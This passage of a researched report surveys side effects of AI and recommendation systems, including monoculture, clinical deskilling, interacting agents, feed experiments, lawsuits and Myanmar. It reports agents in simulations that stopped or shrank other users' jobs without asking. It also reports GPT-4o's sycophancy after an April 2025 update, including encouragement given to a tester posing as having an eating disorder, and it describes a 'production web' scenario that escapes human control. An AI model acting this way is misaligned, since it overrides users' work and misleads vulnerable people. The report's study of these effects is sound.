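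Großmann extends the idea to people's values. If years of contact with AI systems make people more willing to let software act for them, developers who later ask users what they want will get answers that earlier products helped shape. It is hard to say whether this shift is harmful, because it may also have changed how people judge it.

### The same advice to millions of people

Some advice is good only while few people follow it. Critch and Russell point out that if a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the bot persuade a million people, the park becomes terribly crowded. In a longer story, a chatbot for people under stress does well in a six-month trial and then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. It often advises users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Few users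 in the trial knew one another, so even careful testing would have missed what happens after the release, when whole groups of friends get the same advice, take it more seriously because the others are considering it too, and leave their jobs or colleges together.

Critch and Russell's remedy is "scope sensitivity", in which each copy of a system has a rough count of the other copies running and behaves more cautiously when there are many. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with a simpler method, giving each agent a different number in its prompt. Nine copies of a model had to share out requests so that their group could complete eight jobs. Some groups received different numbers, some received the same number for all nine agents, and the rest received none. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of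 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6.00 with none and 5.12 with the same number. Gemini groups averaged 7.25 with different numbers and 5.04 with none.

In both models, agents chose the most popular option about equally often whether their group had different numbers or the same one. Different numbers spread those choices more evenly across the groups, so fewer groups crowded onto the popular option. Sol did worse when agents shared a number than when they had none, probably because all nine reacted to it in the same way. The method failed with a third model, Haiku, which chose the popular option every time. A company could use the method for route planning or restaurant recommendations, where variety does each user little harm. It would not help with medical advice, because the best answer for one patient is often the best for the next.

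Researchers on "algorithmic monoculture" study what happens when many institutions make decisions with the same software. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each firm and still leave society worse off than if the firms had used separate, less accurate evaluators.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one qualified applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same tool, and it makes the same mistakes every time, one in five is rejected by all of them. The average qualified applicant gets one wrongful rejection in both cases, but the shared tool concentrates the rejections on the same people. Those people may end up unemployed, whereas a single rejection would have been a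 nuisance.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of this kind of exclusion. The calculation makes the alternative look better than it is, because human recruiters share prejudices and their mistakes are far from independent. Also, if the number of vacancies stays the same, someone else gets each job that the excluded applicant loses. According to the paper, a single algorithm could reduce or increase applicants' control over their prospects, since it may leave them less able to work towards a better outcome but may also be easier to game. A 2024 analysis by Peng and Garg, summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, suggests that monoculture can help applicants find jobs that suit them, though it makes outcomes more uncertain for those at high risk.

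Buying from different suppliers may not give employers independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. More variety is possible in principle, since many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. But an employer that buys the best model available may get much the same mistakes as its competitors.

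**Narrower ideas.** AI systems may also narrow the range of what people write and invent. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a chatbot, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

AI assistants can make people's work look more alike without making their thinking more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines code from Kaggle, a site for data science contests. Programmers often choose an arbitrary number, called a seed, to start a random number generator. The seed 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, became much more common as AI coding assistants spread. Coding style became more uniform, but contestants' approaches to the problems remained diverse. The paper therefore advises caution about reports that AI is homogenising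 thought, many of which rely on surface similarity. Approaches may still converge among contestants who let AI choose the strategy as well as write the code, and more people will do so as agents take over whole programming tasks.

### Losing skills to a tool

Tools can also change what people can do without them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the box may search less actively, and then miss more growths when no box appears. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such software.

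Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps during colonoscopy in late 2021, and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. After the introduction, the examination date determined whether a patient's doctor used the AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before the change and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of the 795 earlier examinations (28.4%) and 145 of the 648 later ones (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI.

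The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

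Women made up 62% of patients before the change and 55% after it. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the detection rate should have gone up, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It is less clear that patients were harmed. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in both periods, and doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect on either.

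Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% was not statistically significant either, and it almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

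The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors still used it with other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, half the examination rooms had AI throughout, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. A temporary loss doesn't explain that result, but doctors improve with practice, which could have hidden a modest loss over three years.

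The Polish result is a warning sign, but later studies have not confirmed it. Public discussion has been more confident about deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, and describes deskilling as starting to happen in medicine and computing. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it among clinicians only in the Polish study.

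Even if the drop was real, the software may do more good than harm overall. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, a clinic's overall rate improves once it uses the software in more than 43% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different patients. It is also unclear whether the extra detection improves health. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, much of the gain consists of tiny adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet found that the software prevents cancer or deaths from it.

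### Many systems acting at once

Systems that would each be safe on their own can cause harm together. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction and nobody could deduce it from the components alone. They look for risks mainly by constructing scenarios, such as one in which software agents all trade electricity in the same way and make its price swing. Harm of this kind has already occurred in share trading.

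According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the flash crash in US shares on 6 May 2010 began when an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm used a program that matched its sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Many other firms' systems paused when prices moved strangely, which left fewer buyers during the heavy selling.

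An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices soon recovered. Tying sales to volume is sensible when high volume means many willing buyers, which was untrue here only because of what the other programs were doing. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Economists dispute how much his orders mattered, but if he did contribute, part of the harm came from misuse.

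AI agents acting for different consumers now encounter each other too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 77 scenarios in which users with different goals had to share a scarce resource. It compared a single agent serving all users with a team with one agent per user. Teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Groups in which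 this happened usually scored higher, so a company that optimised only the group's total could encourage it.

When a team of AI agents failed, one of them often had all the information needed to succeed. In a simulated clinic, patients needed urgent appointments on a day that was already full. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all of them in 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time. Messaging could also make results worse. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and about 70% when they could, perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained enough information.

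Clearer instructions largely solved the clinic problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put off an urgent patient with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what it heard about other patients, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the computing setting, adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped teams of every size.

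The coordinator is a demanding standard of comparison, since it sees every request and has no single user to favour. Customers of competing companies are unlikely to share one agent. The scenarios also force a conflict, so they don't show how often ordinary users' agents will interfere with each other. But the models that failed could handle each request separately, which suggests that testing one agent with one user is not enough. The automated systems of rival armed forces raise a similar worry, known as a "flash war", which belongs to the discussion of military AI.

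Critch and Russell take the idea much further in a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management, and those that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until mining, construction and manufacturing form a loop that no longer needs human workers or customers. By the time people realise that the loop is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to switch it off. The story assumes that owners and governments fail to act for a long time. The flash crash is weak evidence for that, because people noticed it at once and reversed much of the damage. Critch and Russell's comparison with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down, is better.

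### Electricity and memory chips

All of these products need data centres, which compete with other users for electricity and chips. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 485 terawatt-hours, so AI would add nearly 400 terawatt-hours, more than the United Kingdom uses in a year. The increase may be smaller because grid connections are slow and power equipment is scarce.

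The shortage of memory chips can affect people who never use AI. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) covers a forecast by IDC, a market research firm. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity, and IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than the year before. It expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. AI may not account for all of these changes, and some buyers will keep an old phone or buy a used one.

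Whether higher prices count as harm depends on what happens to the money. Suppose the price of a phone rises from $150 to $190. Someone who still buys it loses $40, but the companies that make the phone and its chips gain $40, so the two cancel out in a simple sum of gains and losses. Someone who valued the phone at $170 goes without it and loses the $20 benefit of buying it at the old price. The data centre's use of the memory may be worth more than that loss. For this reason, economists usually treat such price effects differently from externalities such as pollution.

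The sum leaves out who gains and who loses. Forty dollars matters more to a family buying its first smartphone than to a chipmaker's shareholders, and a family without a phone may also lose access to banking or school messages. It is reasonable to call this a harm to the family and a side effect of AI, since no AI company is trying to make phones more expensive. But an estimate of the total harm should count only the net loss, not the whole rise in prices, perhaps with extra weight for losses to poorer people. It should also exclude the share of demand that comes from training and research, because the estimate is meant to cover harm from products in everyday use.

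Carbon emissions and water use don't cancel out in this way, and research on them is lopsided. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Of the environmental work, 72% dealt with energy and carbon dioxide, while fewer than 5% of the studies considered water. Only 11% examined wider changes in behaviour, such as rebound effects, in which a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it, offsetting some or all of the saving.

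Of the environmental studies, 82% presented AI's effects as positive. Most of them examined particular applications, often tools designed to help the environment, such as software that balances an electricity grid. Among studies of wider changes, 53% presented the effects as positive. Neither figure measures the size of the effects, and the main searches ended in December 2024, before much of the recent growth in data centres.

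## What experiments show about recommendation feeds

Describing how a feed could harm its users is easier than showing that one has. Vendrov and Nixon linked to four sources for the side effects they listed, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment under their essay, judged all four inadequate. Two were news articles. One was a study of what Facebook users believe about the site's algorithm, and if anything it described people using Facebook to keep up their relationships. The last reported that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why this should be attributed to recommender systems when email could as easily be the cause. Shah concluded that the essay had not shown a major problem, but did not conclude that feeds were harmless.

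The comment led Vendrov and Nixon to make their 2021 concession, though they maintained that their main argument did not depend strongly on the harms in question. In the replies, the essay's side argued that ranking posts by users' considered judgement would probably do good whether or not current feeds do damage. Shah doubted this, arguing that it is hard to tell whether a change will help or hurt without a definite problem to fix, and that a feed trained on considered judgements might drop the mindless fun that people enjoy but don't like to endorse.

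Much better evidence has appeared since then, most of it from experiments. When researchers randomly assign users to different feeds, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large for chance must come from the feed. A correlation can't show that a feed makes people angry, because angry people may seek out angry posts.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In the autumn of 2020, academics and Meta staff ran several experiments on American users, and published the first results in July 2023. The outcome that attracted most attention was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100 degrees, and often report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. On a bell-shaped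 distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment on more than 20,000 users each of Facebook and Instagram. Some of them got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and about half as much uncivil content, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). After three months they were no less polarised than users who kept the ranked feed, and about as likely to vote. A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw less political news, but their polarisation did not detectably change.

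A third experiment tested the worry that feeds create "echo chambers" by surrounding people with those who already agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first examined what all active American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50% of it from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from sources on the other side. Only a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources, and political posts made up about 7% of the median user's feed. The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, for some of them, moved like-minded sources lower in the feed for three months, which cut such content from 54% to 36% of what they saw. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule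 out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

These results are strong evidence that a few months of ranking does not make the average user much more hostile. They are weaker evidence about the effect of feeds on a whole country over many years. Participants' friends, and the journalists and politicians they followed, stayed on the normal feed, so ranking still influenced what those people wrote and passed on. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations in all three experiments, while polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. If years of exposure across everyone's social circle had an effect ten times that limit, or 0.3 standard deviations, it would explain more than a quarter of the rise, and the experiments could not have detected it. But polarisation was rising long before feeds existed. The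 economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

The timing causes another difficulty, because Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw, so the ranked feed appeared to contain less misinformation than it normally did. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics controlled the analysis. Iyer notes that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

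### Changing the feed on X

Researchers have since found ways to experiment without a platform's permission. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed before the user sees it. A language model flagged posts that combined several kinds of antidemocratic or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

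The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to feeds in the first three. Among the 1,256 people who completed it, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). They also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, though this had faded by the final survey. Both intervals only just exclude zero. The results are more credible because opposite changes had opposite effects, and because three quarters of participants noticed no difference in their feed and so couldn't easily tailor their answers to it.

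The experiment shows that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's ranking makes those feelings worse, because nobody in it used X without the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking for engagement probably promotes politics. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The sample also excluded people who saw hardly any politics in their feeds.

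Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking itself in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Three quarters had already been using the ranked feed. Among them, the political views of those who switched to the chronological feed did not change, much as in the Meta experiments.

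Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, by contrast, those who moved to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on affective polarisation, party loyalty or wellbeing.

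Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for why switching the ranking on mattered and switching it off did not. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts by political activists than the chronological one (27% against 22%) and a smaller share by news organisations (11% against 27%). People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. If most of the influence comes from early exposure, experiments that switch off the ranking for long-standing users will miss it. This makes the 2020 results less reassuring. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently from those who had not. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference between the two effects, but it can't rule out differences in personality.

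A shift towards conservative opinions isn't a harm in itself, and readers will judge it by their own politics, but people of any party might object that a company's software changed users' opinions without their having asked for it. The shift may have been intended rather than a side effect, if X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted the feed to favour conservatives. The experiment can't show whether he did. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

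The longest trial so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 US election. It gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher, and insults and outrage lower. Another added news from reputable outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it typically widens in the United States in two and a half years. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

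The polarisation result was one of ten main outcomes and passed only the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance, but the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so a change made by the platforms might have had a larger effect. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. This is a small example of what Shah had warned about, that an apparent improvement might also do harm.

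The evidence on political effects is now much stronger than when Shah objected. Ranking can change opinions and feelings, at least on X. The evidence does not show that it radicalises people, since a shift of a degree or two leaves them roughly where they were, and Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for partisan violence.

### Leaving the platform

Other experiments pay people to leave social media altogether. The largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), was also part of the 2020 project. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to deactivate for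 the first week only, so that everyone experienced leaving. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook figure means that a random person who left for six weeks would score better than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time. In a review that Allcott and colleagues cite, psychological treatments have an average effect of 0.27, more than four times the Facebook effect. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the many outcomes they tested.

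People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The trial therefore compares each platform with other apps, and gives little evidence of what would happen if people spent the time with friends or asleep. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. The trial also included only people who had agreed to leave for $25 a week, so it left out those who value the platforms highly.

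Smaller trials have reported larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten of them, with 1,491 participants, and found that cutting down or stopping reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). The participants' average age was 24, and three quarters were women. The larger figure may be real, since some of these trials limited several platforms at once and young women may be more vulnerable. But small trials give results that vary widely by chance, and these ten differed by more than chance would explain. In another trial, *Causal effects of social media use*, young adults who used social media heavily showed no significant improvement in wellbeing, sleep or self-esteem when they cut down.

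These deactivation trials don't isolate the recommender system, because someone who deactivates an account loses friends' messages and photographs along with the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues changed only the feed, and neither found an effect on wellbeing. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that students' mental health got worse when Facebook reached their colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so feed ranking did not cause that harm.

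### The dispute over adolescents

The strongest claims about social media concern teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues use an index of young Americans' emotional state, which fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The timing fits Haidt's account, but many other things changed in those years.

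Studies that compare heavy and light social media users find a link with depression. May and colleagues report that earlier reviews put the correlation between 0.11 and 0.17, so time on social media accounts for about 1% to 3% of the differences in depressive symptoms. One review of adolescents found that the likelihood of symptoms rose by 13% with each extra hour of use a day. However, depressed teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort, so some or all of the link could be due to depression increasing use. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions.

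The companies have also done their own research. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, including a slide about Instagram that read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from asking girls who already had body image issues whether Instagram made those issues better or worse. Meta replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in that survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. People's opinions about what caused their own feelings are weak evidence in either direction. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about Project Mercury, a deactivation study that Meta began in 2020. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and says the method was flawed. The study matters mainly for what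 it suggests Meta knew, since the much larger published trial had results in the same direction.

Sceptics argue that effects of this size are too small to matter. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. A 2025 opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason makes a similar argument about the deactivation trial, noting that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after correction. Even if that result is real and applies to every young person, the effect of 0.041 is only about a ninth of the 0.37 decline.

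A small average effect can still add up to a lot of harm. If everyone's score improved by 0.06 standard deviations, the share of people as badly off as the worst tenth are now would fall from 10% to about 9%, a difference of one person in every hundred. The average may also include a minority who suffer badly. May and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.32 with depression among people whose use resembles an addiction, although cause and effect are at least as hard to separate in that group. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who are still on it, but if the whole class quit, they might see more of each other. No deactivation trial has tested what happens when a whole class quits together.

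The existing trials can't settle the matter for either side because they include hardly any adolescents. Allcott and colleagues recruited only adults, and the sign that Instagram harms women under 25 most came from an analysis they had not planned in advance. Facebook's small average harm to adults is fairly well established, but there is almost no experimental evidence about 14-year-olds, including those whom lawmakers have begun to bar from the platforms because of their age.

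### The 2026 jury verdicts

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits against social media companies, brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court documents as K.G.M. Jurors found that YouTube had been negligent in its design or operation and that this was "a substantial factor" in harming her, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). They reached the same conclusion about Meta. Good Morning America (2026) reported that ten of the 12 jurors sided with her on every question; California requires nine. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

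The verdict concerns legal liability to one person. A civil jury has to decide whether negligence more likely than not contributed to her harm in more than a trivial way, and other causes may have contributed more. "Design or operation" covers features such as notifications and endless scrolling as well as ranking. Whether the jurors were right about K.G.M. is a separate question from whether harm is common among teenagers.

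Jurors also found that YouTube knew or should have known that its site was likely to be dangerous to minors, so in their view the harm was foreseeable. California requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, but malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. The award is therefore consistent with the harm being a side effect that the companies accepted but did not intend.

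*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported in June that both companies had asked the judge for a new trial or a judgment overriding the jury. Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)), as did YouTube (Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)). A higher court could still overturn the verdict. Meta also lost a separate trial in New Mexico, worth $375 million in damages (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). The state had accused the company of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation, so that case is largely about misuse by predators and how far Meta made it easier.

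### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

Nearly all of these experiments measure ordinary use by American adults. They would miss a rare, extremely severe harm in another country. In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts in western Myanmar, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide.

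Hatred of the Rohingya had spread widely on Facebook, which for most people in Myanmar was effectively the whole internet. In its 2018 report, the UN mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March of that year, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role". The mission did not try to measure the effect in its report, and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

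Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence offline and that Facebook had not done enough to prevent it, and Facebook said it agreed. BSR also pointed to conditions outside Facebook's control, including weak legal institutions and a population with little experience judging online information.

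At least three things were going on at once in Myanmar. The army ran a covert propaganda campaign through pages that posed as entertainment or celebrity fan sites, which is misuse. Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese. Reuters found that it had only two in early 2015. The third factor was ranking. If it contributed, the violence against the Rohingya was partly a side effect of a recommender system. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. It cited leaked company documents, including one from 2020 about a video featuring Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came from people Facebook had suggested it to after they watched something else.

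That document shows that recommendations could carry such material to a large audience, but it dates from three years after the massacres, and nobody has comparable figures for 2017. Nobody can rerun that year with a chronological feed, either. Deadly violence against the Rohingya had already broken out in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online, and the army had the weapons and the motive to act without Facebook's help. Ranking probably spread the hatred further and made the campaign easier to justify to the public. Nobody knows how many deaths it added, if any, but even a small share of 10,000 would be a grave harm.

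## What studies show about chatbots

Chatbots leave better records than feeds do. A transcript contains every word the user and the chatbot exchanged, and companies store enormous numbers of transcripts. But transcripts rarely show what the user did afterwards or would have done without the chatbot, and most disputes over harm concern one of those two questions.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

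On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which several hundred million people were then using every week. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had started flattering people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

In the last stage of training, several reward signals rate each answer, for instance on correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the finished model. OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the training data and how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that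 the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

Users complained that ChatGPT praised them extravagantly. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a test from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and it gave it.

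OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations required before a launch measured it. The safety checks focused on malicious users. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the evaluations and the trial.

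Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This was clearly a side effect, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The internal discussions show that it was also foreseeable. The extent of the damage is unknown because nobody measured what happened to the people who took the advice.

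### How readily chatbots take the user's side

GPT-4o's flattery stood out because it appeared within days. A chatbot that had always sided with its users a little too readily would not have caused the same outcry. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this milder flattery in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models.

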